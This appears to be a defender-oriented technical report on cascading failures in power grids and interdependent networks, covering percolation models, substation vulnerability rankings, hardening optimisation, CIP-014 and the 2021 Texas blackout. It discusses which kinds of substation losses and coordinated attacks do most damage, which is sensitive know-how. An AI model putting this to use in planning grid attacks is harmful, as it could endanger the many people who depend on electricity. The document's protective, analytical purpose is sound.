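Suppose an accident removes nodes from A at random and leaves a share *p* of them. Let *P<sub>A</sub>*(*s*) be the fraction of surviving nodes that belong to A's giant component when a random share *s* of A survives, and define *P<sub>B</sub>*(*s*) the same way for B. The cascade then proceeds in rounds.

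1. A breaks into pieces. The share of its nodes still in the giant component is *p*<sub>1</sub> = *p*·*P<sub>A</sub>*(*p*).
2. B loses the partners of all the failed nodes. B's links are unrelated to A's, so the survivors are a random sample of B, and the share that stays in its giant component is *p*<sub>2</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>·*P<sub>B</sub>*(*p*<sub>1</sub>).
3. A loses the partners of the nodes that have just failed in B. The nodes outside A's giant component had already failed, so it makes no difference if the calculation removes the same fraction of them too. A therefore behaves as if the original accident had left a share *p*·*P<sub>B</sub>*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) instead of *p*.

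Each later round repeats the third step, with the networks taking turns. The cascade ends when another round changes nothing. If *y* is the share of A that appears to have survived the original accident, and *x* is the same quantity for B, then

$$x=p\,P_A(y),\qquad y=p\,P_B(x)$$

and the share of nodes still working in each network is *x*·*P<sub>B</sub>*(*x*), which equals *y*·*P<sub>A</sub>*(*y*).

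For two large random networks that both have an average of *k* links per node, the equations reduce to one. If *S* is the share of nodes still working at the end, then

$$S=p\,(1-e^{-kS})^2$$

The term *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup> is the chance that a node has no link to the working part of its network, so the bracket is the chance that it has at least one. The bracket is squared because a node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other network. For a single network, the same reasoning gives *S* = *p*(1 − *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup>).

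The collapse is sudden because the bracket is squared. When *S* is small, the bracket is approximately *kS*. A single network therefore has a tiny giant component when *pk* is slightly more than 1, and this component shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls to 1/*k*. With two networks, the right-hand side is approximately *pk*²*S*², which is much smaller than *S* when *S* is small. A tiny working part therefore cannot survive, and the pair keeps either a large one or none.

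To find the threshold, write *f* for *e*<sup>−*kS*</sup>. The equation becomes

$$kp=\frac{-\ln f}{(1-f)^2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *f* = *e*<sup>−(1−*f*)/2*f*</sup>, which gives *f* = 0.28467. Below the corresponding value of *p* there is no solution except total failure, so the critical fraction is

$$p_c=\frac{1}{2kf(1-f)}=\frac{2.4554}{k}$$

compared with 1/*k* for a single network. At the threshold, the working share is 1.2564/*k*.

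The published constant is the correct one for checking the derivation. The abstract of an earlier version, by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), misprints it as 2.445. In that version's equation 22, the denominator should be 2*f* − 2*f*², not 2*f*² + 2*f*.

A single network with an average of four links per node loses its giant component, the connected cluster that spans much of the network, after random failures remove 75% of its nodes. A pair of such networks that depend on each other collapses after losing about 39%. The collapse is abrupt, with the share of working nodes dropping from about 31% to zero at the threshold.

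| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The dependent pair looks almost as robust as the single network when 20% of the nodes are gone. If a real system behaved like this, its owners would get little warning of the threshold from small failures.

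Removing 40% of the nodes leaves 53% working after the first round, 43% after the second and 39% after the third. Losses then slow to about two percentage points a round before accelerating again, and the last nodes fail in round 15. Valdez and colleagues suggest defenders could use the slow stage to stop a cascade with few resources. Rounds in the model have no specified length, however, and Italy had less than three minutes between the second line's failure and the blackout.

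The threshold also depends on how well connected each network is. Havlin and colleagues report that the sudden drop becomes smaller when one network has many more links per node than the other. As this difference grows, the pair's behavior approaches that of the less connected network alone. A communication network with many alternative routes would therefore make the grid that depends on it only slightly more fragile.

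### Why well-connected nodes become a weakness

Albert and colleagues found that a few very well-connected nodes, or hubs, protect a single network against random failures. In scale-free networks, the share of nodes with *k* links is proportional to *k*<sup>−λ</sup>, so a smaller λ means a broader spread between hubs and ordinary nodes. If λ is 3 or less, a very large network keeps a giant component as long as any nonzero share of its nodes survives random failures.

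Buldyrev and colleagues found that this protection disappears when two such networks depend on each other. Random pairing can make a hub with 50 links depend on a node with only one. If that node's only neighbour fails, it drops out of its network's giant component, and the hub fails too. For the same average number of links per node, a broader spread also means more nodes with few links, which are the easiest to cut off.

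In simulations of paired 50,000-node networks that all averaged four links per node, the pair in which every node had exactly four links survived the most damage. The pair in which the number of links per node varied most survived the least. The order is reversed for single networks.

A ranking that counts only links within the grid would miss this weakness, because an important substation may rely on a poorly connected communication node. But the effect depends on substations and communication nodes being paired at random, so a utility that gives its most important substations the best-connected nodes should avoid much of it.

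### Independent nodes and shared routes

Real networks rarely depend on each other at every node. Some communication sites have emergency power, and some substations keep working without instructions. Parshani and colleagues extended the model to cover these cases, and Havlin and colleagues describe the results. The pair still collapsed suddenly when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on the other network, but declined smoothly, much like a single network, when only 10% did.

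In another version of the model, every node in B depended on A, but some nodes in A could work without B. Once enough nodes in A were independent, the networks no longer collapsed suddenly. If A is the grid and B is its communication network, a utility can remove the risk of sudden collapse by ensuring that enough substations keep working when they lose their data links, even if every communication site still needs mains power.

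Geography weakens the model's conclusion further. In *Percolation transitions are not always sharpened by making networks interdependent*, Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) confirmed the sudden collapse for random networks. But when they tested lattices, in which each node links only to its neighbours, two fully dependent lattices declined continuously, and less sharply than one lattice alone. Power lines also mostly connect nearby places, although power grids are not lattices.

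Radicchi (2015), in *Percolation in real interdependent networks*, developed a method for analysing real pairs of networks by separating the links that both networks share from those found in only one. The pair declines smoothly if shared links dominate, but otherwise it can collapse abruptly, even when the networks are small. Shared links help because a group of nodes that stays connected in one network also stays connected in the other, so each round of the cascade disconnects fewer nodes.

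A utility that runs its data cables along its power lines creates this kind of overlap, which makes a cascade between the networks less likely to keep growing. It also creates a geographic dependency, because a single local event can damage both the line and the cable. Separate routes reduce that risk but protect less well against the repeated fragmentation in the model. Since the Italian record shows no such fragmentation, separate routes seem the better investment for most utilities.

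### When connections between grids absorb load

The lines that failed in 2003 connected one power grid to another and carried load between them, which the one-to-one model leaves out. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied such connections with a sandpile model. They dropped grains of load on random nodes, and any node that exceeded its capacity passed its grains to its neighbours, which could then overflow too. They ran the model on two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them, and on simplified random versions of those grids.

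A few connections between the networks made the largest cascades less likely, for the same reason that moderate sharing helped in Zhuang and colleagues' model. In the random version, raising the share of nodes with an outside link from 0.05% to 7.5% made a cascade across more than half of one network about 70% less likely. Adding more links beyond that point raised the chance again, because cascades could spread in from the other network and the added capacity meant the whole system carried more load that could spread in a large cascade.

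No single number of links is best for every network. The number that minimised a network's largest cascades made its small ones more common, and the best number differed between two unequal grids. Links that reduced the risk to one grid could also worsen the largest cascades across both.

The 7.5% comes from a model of sand, which does not flow like electricity, so it is not a planning figure. But the general pattern fits Italy better than the one-to-one model does. Imports let Italy run fewer of its own power stations at night, and losing all the northern connections at once left a shortfall that the isolated Italian grid could not make up. According to UCTE, operators then used the connections with France, Switzerland and Slovenia to help restore the north. Several attempts to restart Sicily's grid on its own failed, and its power came back through a cable from the mainland.

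### When a control network helps the grid

Control networks exist to help operators prevent blackouts, but the one-to-one model omits this benefit. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) added this benefit to a power-flow model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links. They built the communication network by copying the grid and randomly rewiring 10% of the link ends, and varied the share of grid nodes connected to it.

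In the simulation, a control centre collected measurements every minute from the nodes it could reach. It calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines, then sent instructions to make them. Korkali and colleagues disabled 5% of the nodes at random, repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, and recorded how often the grid could still serve at least half its load. They compared three designs with the one-to-one model, for which they instead recorded how often at least half the nodes stayed connected.

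| Design | Effect of a local power loss on the communication node | Effect of a communication failure on the grid node | Result of connecting more nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None, thanks to backup power | Does not arise | More robust |
| Non-ideal | May fail | Keeps working, but the control centre cannot see or adjust it | More robust |
| Vulnerable | May fail | Its generation and load fail too | Less robust |
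| One-to-one model | Fails | Fails | Less robust |

The first two designs did best with every node connected, while the one-to-one model always did best with no connections. The comparison between the non-ideal and vulnerable designs is the most useful, because communication nodes can lose power in both. Connecting more nodes helped if a grid node survived the loss of its control link and did harm if it did not.

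Korkali and colleagues say the vulnerable design departs substantially from industry standards, and Italy's experience supports them. Losing data from large areas slowed the restoration there, but crews could still operate substations by hand. A utility should nevertheless check how each of its sites behaves without a data link, because a controller that shuts down a generator whenever it loses contact would recreate the vulnerable design. This check is likely to cost less than building a second communication network, and it addresses the condition that reversed the result.

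These experiments measure protection against random failures, with a control centre that always sends correct instructions. An intruder who took over the centre could send harmful instructions to every connected node. Korkali and colleagues acknowledge that automation may let cyberattacks reach more critical components, but they did not simulate this. Connecting more nodes could therefore make a grid safer in a storm but more exposed to an AI-enabled attack. Local limits that the control centre cannot override would reduce that exposure if an intruder could not change them remotely.

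## The United States grid: which substations matter most

The United States has about 55,000 transmission substations, where high-voltage lines meet and transformers change the voltage. Utilities cannot guard all of them against a determined attacker, so they need to know which losses would do the most damage. Researchers have ranked substations in several ways since 2004. The rankings disagree, partly because some use maps of the lines and others use calculations of the power flowing through them.

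### Ranking by position on the map

Réka Albert, one of the physicists who compared random and targeted removal in 2000, later applied the same approach to electricity. *Structural Vulnerability of the North American Power Grid* (Albert, Albert and Nakarado, 2004) used a commercial map with 14,099 nodes and 19,657 lines. The nodes were 1,633 power plants, 10,287 transmission substations and 2,179 distribution substations, which feed local networks. Substations with only one high-voltage line were classed as distribution substations.

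The map did not show how much power each line carried, so Albert and colleagues gave each transmission substation a "load" equal to the number of shortest paths from power plants that ran through it. About 40% of substations were on a few hundred paths at most, while 1% were on a million or more.

They measured damage by connectivity loss,

$$CL=1-\left\langle\frac{N_g^i}{N_g}\right\rangle_i$$

where *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of power plants at the start, *N<sub>g</sub><sup>i</sup>* is the number that distribution substation *i* can still reach, and the brackets mean an average over all distribution substations. If every distribution substation can reach only a quarter of the plants, the loss is 75%.

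Removing power plants or randomly chosen transmission substations did little harm beyond the loss of those facilities. Removing the 4% of transmission substations with the highest loads raised connectivity loss to as much as 60%. When the researchers recalculated the loads after every ten removals, removing 2% caused almost the same loss, and removing 8% disconnected nearly every distribution substation from all power plants.

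Those are large attacks, since 2% of the transmission substations is about 200 sites and 4% is about 400. The paper is therefore weak evidence that the grid depends on a handful of sites. But it counts a distribution substation as connected if any path to a power plant survives, even one that could not carry the power. This leaves out overloads, which could make a much smaller attack just as damaging.

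### The claim about low-load nodes

Wang and Rong (2009), in *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid*, reached a surprising conclusion: removing the nodes with the lowest loads could do more harm than removing those with the highest. They also had no measured power flows, and calculated each node's load from its links as

$$L_j=\Big(k_j\sum_{m}k_m\Big)^{a}$$

where *k<sub>j</sub>* is the number of links node *j* has, the sum adds up the links of its neighbours, and *a* is a number the researchers can vary. A larger *a* makes the loads more unequal. Low-load nodes were the more harmful ones to lose when *a* was below 0.7, and the two attacks did almost the same damage at 0.7.

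A small example shows why *a* matters so much. Suppose a failed node's load divides equally among its neighbours. One node has two neighbours, and every node around it has two links. Another node has six neighbours, each with one other link, which leads to a node with two links.

| Value of *a* | Rise in each neighbour's load when the two-link node fails | Rise in each neighbour's load when the six-link node fails |
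|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.73 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |

The two-link node has less load to pass on, but only two neighbours to take it. The six-link node spreads its load across more neighbours, so losing it does less harm until *a* is large enough for its greater load to outweigh the wider spread. (The crossover is close to Wang and Rong's 0.7 only by coincidence.) The finding therefore depends on a formula for load that nobody has derived from the grid's physics.

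The paper still caused alarm in Washington. In September 2009 a Department of Homeland Security spokesman said the department had not reviewed the research but was "very interested in the findings", according to IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher details vulnerability of West Coast power grid*. At a U.S. House hearing in March 2010, Representative Ed Royce cited testimony by Larry Wortzel, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China. Royce described the paper as a study of how to bring down the whole West Coast grid by attacking a small part of it.

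Bay reported in *Cyber-vulnerabilities* that Wang, a student at Dalian University of Technology in China, said the aim was to reduce vulnerabilities. The result that worried the officials holds for some values of *a* and reverses for others. A utility that took it literally would have moved guards from its busiest substations to its least busy ones.

### A test with power flows

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested both claims on the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves most of the eastern United States and Canada. They separately simulated each of 40 of its 136 control areas, which together contain 29,261 of its 49,907 nodes.

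In each area they removed up to ten nodes, one after another, chosen at random or by one of four rankings: most links, most shortest paths through the node, most power flowing through it, or least power. After each loss, the model recalculated the flows and disconnected overloaded lines, starting with the most overloaded. If the area broke into islands, generators adjusted their output by up to 10%. If that was not enough, the model shut down generators or shed load until supply matched demand. They measured the size of the blackout by the total load shed by the end.

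Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of an area's load on average. Removing ten random nodes blacked out 20%, and removing the ten that carried the least power blacked out 5%. Hines and colleagues point out that they measured load differently from Wang and Rong, but they conclude that nodes that carry little power add little to the grid's vulnerability.

The 72% is a share of one control area, not of the eastern United States. Areas in the study averaged 732 nodes, so ten nodes were about 1.4% of an average area. The study simulated each area separately, so the real blackout could be smaller if neighbouring areas helped, or larger if they became overloaded too.

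Removing the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths, the targets Albert and colleagues chose, caused larger blackouts than removing random nodes. But their measure of damage, connectivity loss, was a poor guide to how large a particular blackout would be.

| Nodes removed | Correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Most links | 0.62 | 39% |
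| Most power | 0.55 | 30% |
| Least power | 0.29 | 8% |
| Random | 0.21 | 4% |
| Most shortest paths | 0.14 | 2% |
| All simulations | 0.48 | 23% |

The right-hand column is the square of the correlation. Many simulations with a connectivity loss below 10% ended in very large blackouts, because an area can stay connected while its lines overload. Which attack was worst also depended on the measure of damage. Attacks on the nodes on the most shortest paths were worst by path length, attacks on the nodes with the most links were worst by connectivity loss, and attacks on the nodes carrying the most power were worst by blackout size.

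Hines and colleagues nevertheless recommend defending substations that score highly on any of the three rankings. That seems right as a first screen, because all three did better than chance. But it doesn't show which of those substations to protect first, which matters when a utility can afford to protect only five out of fifty.

### Why power skips the neighbours

Many topological models pass a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours, but electricity follows Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how currents divide in a circuit. In the simplified calculation that Hines and colleagues use, the power flowing from node *i* to node *j* is

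$$F_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i-\theta_j}{X_{ij}}$$

where θ is the phase of the alternating voltage at each node and *X<sub>ij</sub>* is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. If several routes join the same two points, each carries power in inverse proportion to its total reactance.

Suppose a power station sends 100 MW to a city by three routes, and the first has half the reactance of each of the others, so it carries 50 MW and they carry 25 MW each. The first route runs through three substations in a row, and the middle one fails. A neighbour model adds half of the lost 50 MW to each of the two remaining substations, raising their loads to 75 MW. In the real circuit, their loads fall to zero because their route is broken, and the other two routes rise to 50 MW each.

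The neighbour model therefore predicts overloads at two substations that now carry nothing and misses the doubling on two routes that may be many miles away, so a defender using it would reinforce the wrong equipment.

### How much physics is enough

The calculation above, called DC power flow, leaves out voltage problems, which helped bring down the Italian grid in 2003. The fuller AC calculation includes them but takes longer and sometimes fails to reach a solution. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues, 2013) measures how much accuracy each simplification loses.

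One study removed components from a standard test grid with 24 nodes and 38 lines in 1,000 random orders, once for nodes and once for lines. It then compared nine simpler measures with the unserved load in the AC model. Measures that contained more physical information generally had smaller errors. Topological measures estimated the average damage reasonably well but were often far off in individual cases.

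The size of the largest connected part of the grid sometimes overestimated the damage, because this measure counts self-sufficient islands as failed. The more physical measures, including DC power flow, nearly always underestimated it. The blackouts that Hines and colleagues simulated might therefore have been larger with an AC model, though LaRocca and colleagues did not simulate cascades or deliberate attacks.

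A simple measure that matched generating capacity to demand, without calculating how power divides between routes, did surprisingly well when nodes failed. It did less well when lines failed because it left out the limits on the surviving lines. A utility short of data could use this measure to narrow its list of substations, then run the AC model on those that remain.

### Lines that fail again and again

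A cascade can start at one substation and then overload a different part of the grid. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, looked for the lines that overload. They modelled the grid of the United States and southern Canada using 46 snapshots recorded between 2008 and 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. Each simulation began with the loss of three random lines. The remaining lines heated up according to the power they carried, and whenever one failed from overheating, the model recalculated the flows.

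Only 10.8% of connections ever failed by overheating in any of the simulations. A fifth of those, about 2% of the whole network, accounted for 85% of such failures. Yang and colleagues called a line vulnerable if it had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of overheating in a simulated event. Under a given set of conditions, the vulnerable lines were a very small part of each grid:

- In Texas, an average of 48 lines out of 7,637, or 0.6%.
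- In the western grid, an average of 81 out of 20,397, or 0.4%.

The list of vulnerable lines partly changed with conditions. Lines vulnerable under two or more sets of conditions were 2.9 times as common in Texas as chance would produce, and 5.9 times as common in the west. Average cascade size varied much more, by a factor of ten to a hundred between conditions, so a substation that is safe to lose on a mild evening may be critical on another day.

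Vulnerable lines were mostly in the well-connected core. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overheated, because power cannot be rerouted through them. Large cascades (at least 300 MW of lost load) tended to start from failures close to one another and to a vulnerable line. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), a related paper by the same researchers, identified groups of lines that tend to fail together, some of them surprisingly large.

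Yang and colleagues suggest upgrading only the lines that have themselves failed before. Lines that lost power because others failed were nearly four times as common in the simulations, but upgrading them would do little. The researchers also warn that raising the capacity of vulnerable lines could make other lines vulnerable, so a utility would have to repeat the analysis after each upgrade.

This gives defenders two lists, one of substations that could start a cascade and one of lines that would carry it further. The second is more useful when defenders don't know what an attacker will target, because the same few lines overheated after many different starting failures. But each starting failure was a random loss of three lines, and a deliberate attack that disabled several whole substations could overload lines that aren't on the list.

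### Choosing what to harden

Rankings give each site a score of its own, but the damage from losing one site can depend on which others are lost with it. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, take account of this with defender-attacker optimisation. The defender first spends a limited budget on hardening. The attacker sees what the defender has done and chooses the most damaging attack on what remains. In the three-level version, the operator then runs the damaged system as well as possible. In symbols, the defender solves

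$$\min_{h}\;\max_{a}\;\min_{y}\;\text{loss}(h,a,y)$$

where *h* is the choice of sites to harden, *a* is the attack and *y* is the operator's response. Brown and colleagues applied models of this kind to the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a section of the border and an electrical transmission system.

Suppose substations A and B serve the same 100 MW of customers, and either can supply them alone. Substation C is the only supply for another 60 MW. The defender can harden one site, and a hardened site cannot be disabled.

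| Site hardened | Worst loss from a one-site attack | Worst loss from a two-site attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 MW | 100 MW |
| A or B | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| C | 0 MW | 100 MW |

C is the best site to harden against an attacker who can disable only one site, because losing A or B alone does no harm. If the attacker can disable two, hardening A or B is better, since either keeps the 100 MW supplied. No single ranking of the three sites is therefore right for both attackers. If there is enough money to harden two sites, protecting C and either A or B reduces the worst loss to zero, however many sites the attacker can disable.

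A defender who does not know which attacker to expect can base the choice on *p*, the probability that an attack, if one happens, hits two sites. Hardening C gives an expected worst loss of 100*p* MW, while hardening A or B gives 60 MW for either type of attack, so A or B is the better choice once *p* is above 60%. If AI makes coordinated attacks easier, it can change which substations should be protected, even if the grid stays the same.

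The method's main weakness is that its answer can depend heavily on the capacity planners assume the attacker has. They can at least solve the problem for several capacities and see which sites appear in most of the answers. The method also assumes that the attacker sees the defences and chooses the best targets. This is pessimistic for most real attackers, but it becomes more reasonable if AI can do the analysis for them.

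### The regulator's nine substations

In March 2014 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on an unpublished study by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states. According to the newspaper, the study found that losing nine of the country's 55,000 transmission substations on a hot summer day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. The newspaper did not name the sites.

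FERC's acting chair, Cheryl LaFleur, called the publication of sensitive details highly irresponsible. The Energy Department's inspector general later reported that at least one FERC presentation on the subject should have been classified from the start. Secrecy is reasonable here, but it prevents outside engineers from checking the model, and people have cited the number nine ever since without its assumptions.

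The eastern, western and Texas grids operate separately, with only limited links between them, so an overload in one does not spread freely into the others. A coast-to-coast blackout would need successful attacks in all three. If each of nine attempts had an independent 90% chance of success, all nine would succeed about 39% of the time. The study also assumed a day of very high demand. Yang and colleagues' results support the idea that conditions matter a great deal, but a grid can also fail outside the hottest hours, as Italy's did at 3 a.m. in September.

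Nine substations is far fewer than the dozens to hundreds of targets that GovAI thinks a $100 billion attack would require. The estimates differ partly because making a grid collapse takes fewer losses than keeping it down for a week. Italy, for example, had nearly all its power back within a day. The difference is smaller if attackers destroy large transformers, which can take many months to replace. Spare transformers may therefore limit the damage more than protecting a tenth substation would.

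### How CIP-014 selects sites

A few days before the newspaper report, FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write a physical security standard for the most important substations. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, in November 2014. CIP-014 selects sites in two steps.

The first step is a screen based mainly on voltage and connections. Every substation operating at 500 kilovolts or more passes. A substation operating between 200 and 499 kilovolts passes if it connects to at least three others at 200 kilovolts or more and scores above 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts adds 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts adds 1,300. Three 345-kilovolt lines therefore give a substation enough points, at 3,900, while four 230-kilovolt lines give it only 2,800. Some other sites qualify for their role in grid operating limits or in supplying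 nuclear plants.

In the second step, the owner studies whether losing the substation could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading within an interconnection. An independent reviewer checks the study. If the study finds the substation critical, its owner must assess the threats to it and write a security plan, which another outside reviewer checks. Owners repeat the study at least every 30 months if they have a critical site, and at least every 60 months if they do not.

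The screen is a topological measure that counts links, weighted by voltage. Hines and colleagues' results suggest that this is acceptable for a first pass if the second step uses a good power-flow model. But in the second step, owners generally test the loss of one substation at a time, which in the three-site example would find C and miss both A and B. Two substations that back each other up may also belong to different owners, neither of whom has a reason to study the pair.

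The third version of the standard, in force since June 2022, kept the selection rules and mainly changed where owners could store their evidence. In December 2022, after gunfire at two substations cut power to about 45,000 customers, FERC told NERC to review the standard. NERC reported in April 2023 that it had found no evidence that a wider screen would identify more critical substations, but that owners carried out the second step inconsistently. It opened a project that year to tighten the requirements.

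CIP-014 covers physical attacks. NERC's separate cybersecurity standards use the same points system to decide which substations' control systems need more protection. Reusing the system is sensible, but an intruder who compromises a control centre may reach many substations at once, including ones that individually score too low to qualify for that protection. For AI-enabled attacks, utilities would need to rank groups of sites that share a control centre, supplier or remote connection, as well as individual sites.

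### What machine learning can add

Groups of substations are hard to test mainly because there are so many combinations. An average control area in Hines and colleagues' study has about 268,000 possible pairs of nodes and 65 million groups of three. AC simulations are also slow. Even on LaRocca and colleagues' 24-node grid, the AC model took about 35 times as long as the simplest topological measures. A model trained on a sample of AC simulations could quickly estimate the damage from the remaining combinations, so that only the worst need a full calculation.

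LaRocca and colleagues tried a simple form of this, using regression to combine several easily computed measures into one prediction of the AC result. The combined measures predicted the damage better than any one measure, and when a single node failed, the error of the best combination was close to zero. Modern methods can fit much more complicated relationships, though they still need power-flow simulations as training data.

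In *TANGCO*, Irsoy, Akoglu and Yagan (2026) trained a neural network to distribute a fixed amount of spare capacity across a network's nodes so that as many nodes as possible would survive a cascade. The neural network learned by proposing distributions and testing them in a simulator. On ten networks, five of them real, it beat the best of four simple rules in almost every test.

Its results on the western US grid, with 4,941 nodes, were much weaker. With total spare capacity equal to 75% of total load, the neural network raised the average share of nodes that survived from 2.2% to 3.4%. In most tests with 50% spare capacity, it didn't help, because no distribution of that capacity let the grid survive the loss of even about 1% of its nodes. The areas that Hines and colleagues studied kept 80% of their load on average after losing about 1.4% of their nodes at random. The grids and margins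 differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the simulator is much more fragile than a power grid.

The simulator passes a failed node's load to its neighbours, the rule that Hines and colleagues criticised. Because load moves only that far, it is unsurprising that the network learned most of what it needed from each node's immediate neighbours. It would have to learn something different for electricity. Irsoy and colleagues also trained it only on random failures, leaving out targeted attacks, which they say need a worst-case objective.

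A defender's model should therefore be trained on power-flow simulations that include deliberately chosen combinations of losses. A better test of the model than average error is how many of the worst combinations in a full simulation also appear on its shortlist. Average error can be low even if the model estimates a million harmless pairs correctly and misses the dangerous one.

Attackers can use the same methods, but they may lack the data. Both Hines et al. and Yang et al. got their grid data from FERC through a restricted process. Someone with only a public map could do better than choosing substations at random, but connectivity loss explained less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. The planning files would remove much of that uncertainty, so utilities should protect them, including the copies held by consultants and reviewers, as carefully as the substations they describe.

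## Gas and electricity: Texas in 2021

In February 2021 a long cold spell left more than 4.5 million people in Texas without electricity, some of them for four days. Gas-fired power stations ran short of gas, and some gas sites stopped because they had lost electricity. The two networks therefore depended on each other, which makes Texas a better test of interdependence than Italy, where the data links failed hours after the grid.

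FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) is the fullest account. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the power cuts, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Burst pipes and power cuts also lowered water pressure, and cities told more than 14 million people, about three times as many as lost electricity, to boil their water.

### Four minutes below the limit

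The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state and can import only about 1,220 MW from its neighbours. Ice began to stop wind turbines on 8 February, and gas production was already falling. At 8 p.m. on 14 February demand reached 69,871 MW, a winter record. About 6,000 MW of generation failed in the three hours after 10 p.m., more than half of it because equipment froze.

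When supply falls short of demand, a grid's frequency drops below normal, which is 60 hertz in the United States. ERCOT called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use, then started load shedding at 1:20 a.m.

| Time on 15 February | Frequency when ERCOT gave the order (Hz) | Total load shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.82 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.50 | 5,000 |
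| 1:55 a.m. | 59.31 | 8,500 |

Five generators producing a combined 1,712 MW stopped or ran down to zero between 1:44 and 1:49. At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which started a nine-minute timer on the devices that protect generators from damage. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected and the whole grid might have gone down. The frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, which left the margin given in the headline of KTTZ's *Texas' power grid was 4 minutes and 37 seconds away from collapsing* (2021).

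The loss of another large generating unit may have been a more immediate danger than the timer. At 1:54 ERCOT had 1,044 MW of fast reserves, less than half the 2,300 MW it aims to keep in case two of its largest units fail together. Losing one more large unit could have pushed the frequency below 59.3 hertz, where automatic load shedding begins. The load shedding might have saved the grid, or the sudden drop in demand might have made the frequency overshoot and disconnected more generators. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

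Failures also cascaded within the grid. Low or fast-changing frequency made coal and gas units disconnect or reduce their output, removing nearly 4,000 MW of generation. One 933 MW coal unit stopped because the frequency rose too quickly for its boiler once load shedding took effect.

ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts by 2 a.m., and the frequency returned to normal a few minutes later. But power stations kept failing, and the cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening. ERCOT ordered the last customers reconnected at 11:55 p.m. on 17 February, more than 70 hours after the first cut.

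### How much was the cold and how much was the loop

For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of the generation ERCOT had expected was unavailable. FERC and NERC also break down the losses by cause. That breakdown counts each unit's full rated capacity, which gives higher totals because wind farms rarely produce their full rating.

| Cause of lost capacity in ERCOT (MW) | Midnight, start of 15 February | Noon, 15 February | 5 p.m., 16 February |
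|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 17,308 | 29,680 | 26,918 |
| Fuel supply | 2,435 | 4,194 | 6,746 |
| Mechanical or electrical faults | 5,659 | 7,432 | 8,038 |
| Other unplanned | 1,015 | 3,617 | 1,598 |
| Planned | 1,859 | 1,859 | 1,812 |
| Total | 28,276 | 46,782 | 45,112 |

Freezing, a common cause, accounted for two-thirds of the rise in unplanned losses between midnight and noon on 15 February, while fuel supply problems accounted for less than a tenth. Mechanical faults also became more frequent as temperatures fell, so the cold probably caused more than two-thirds of the rise.

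Wells froze, or their owners shut them to prevent freezing, and the power stations they supplied then ran short of gas. This cascade ran only from gas to electricity, so most of the fuel problem was not part of the loop either. Across Texas and the neighbouring states, 60% of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems failed or lost output before any grid operator began load shedding.

Loss of electricity caused between 21.5% and 23.5% of the fall in gas production (the report gives both figures). If it caused the same share of ERCOT's fuel losses, the loop removed about 1,500 MW, or 3% of all unplanned losses on the afternoon of 16 February. That may be too high, because ice also brought down power lines and nobody knows how many gas sites lost power through load shedding. Attributing the whole rise in fuel losses after midnight on 15 February to load shedding gives a generous upper estimate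 of about 4,300 MW, or 10%.

Other accounts give gas a larger role. In the first week, The Texas Tribune (2021) called gas supply failures the most significant cause of the crisis. *Power Outages Up and Down the Natural Gas Supply Chain Impacted Production* (2021), published by the state's oil and gas association (TXOGA), presents a commissioned analysis that named power cuts as the main reason gas production fell. The association had an interest in that conclusion, and official figures contradict it, showing that freezing and other weather problems caused 58% of the decline.

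### Why the loop did not run away

ERCOT cut up to 20,000 MW of demand and lost at most about 4,300 MW of supply as a result, or 0.22 MW for each megawatt cut. At that ratio, each round of cuts would be about a fifth the size of the one before, so a shortage of 1,000 MW would grow to about 1,280 MW and stop. The shortage could have grown without limit only if the ratio had reached 1.

The gas network had several buffers that the one-to-one model applied to Italy leaves out. Most pipeline compressors, which keep the gas moving, run on gas from the pipe instead of electricity, and all the pipeline operators that gave investigators data had backup power at their major sites. Operators reported 128 problems at compressor stations. About 16% of those reduced the flow of gas, and power cuts caused only four of them. Operators also drew on stored gas, and some power stations could switch to oil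 kept on site.

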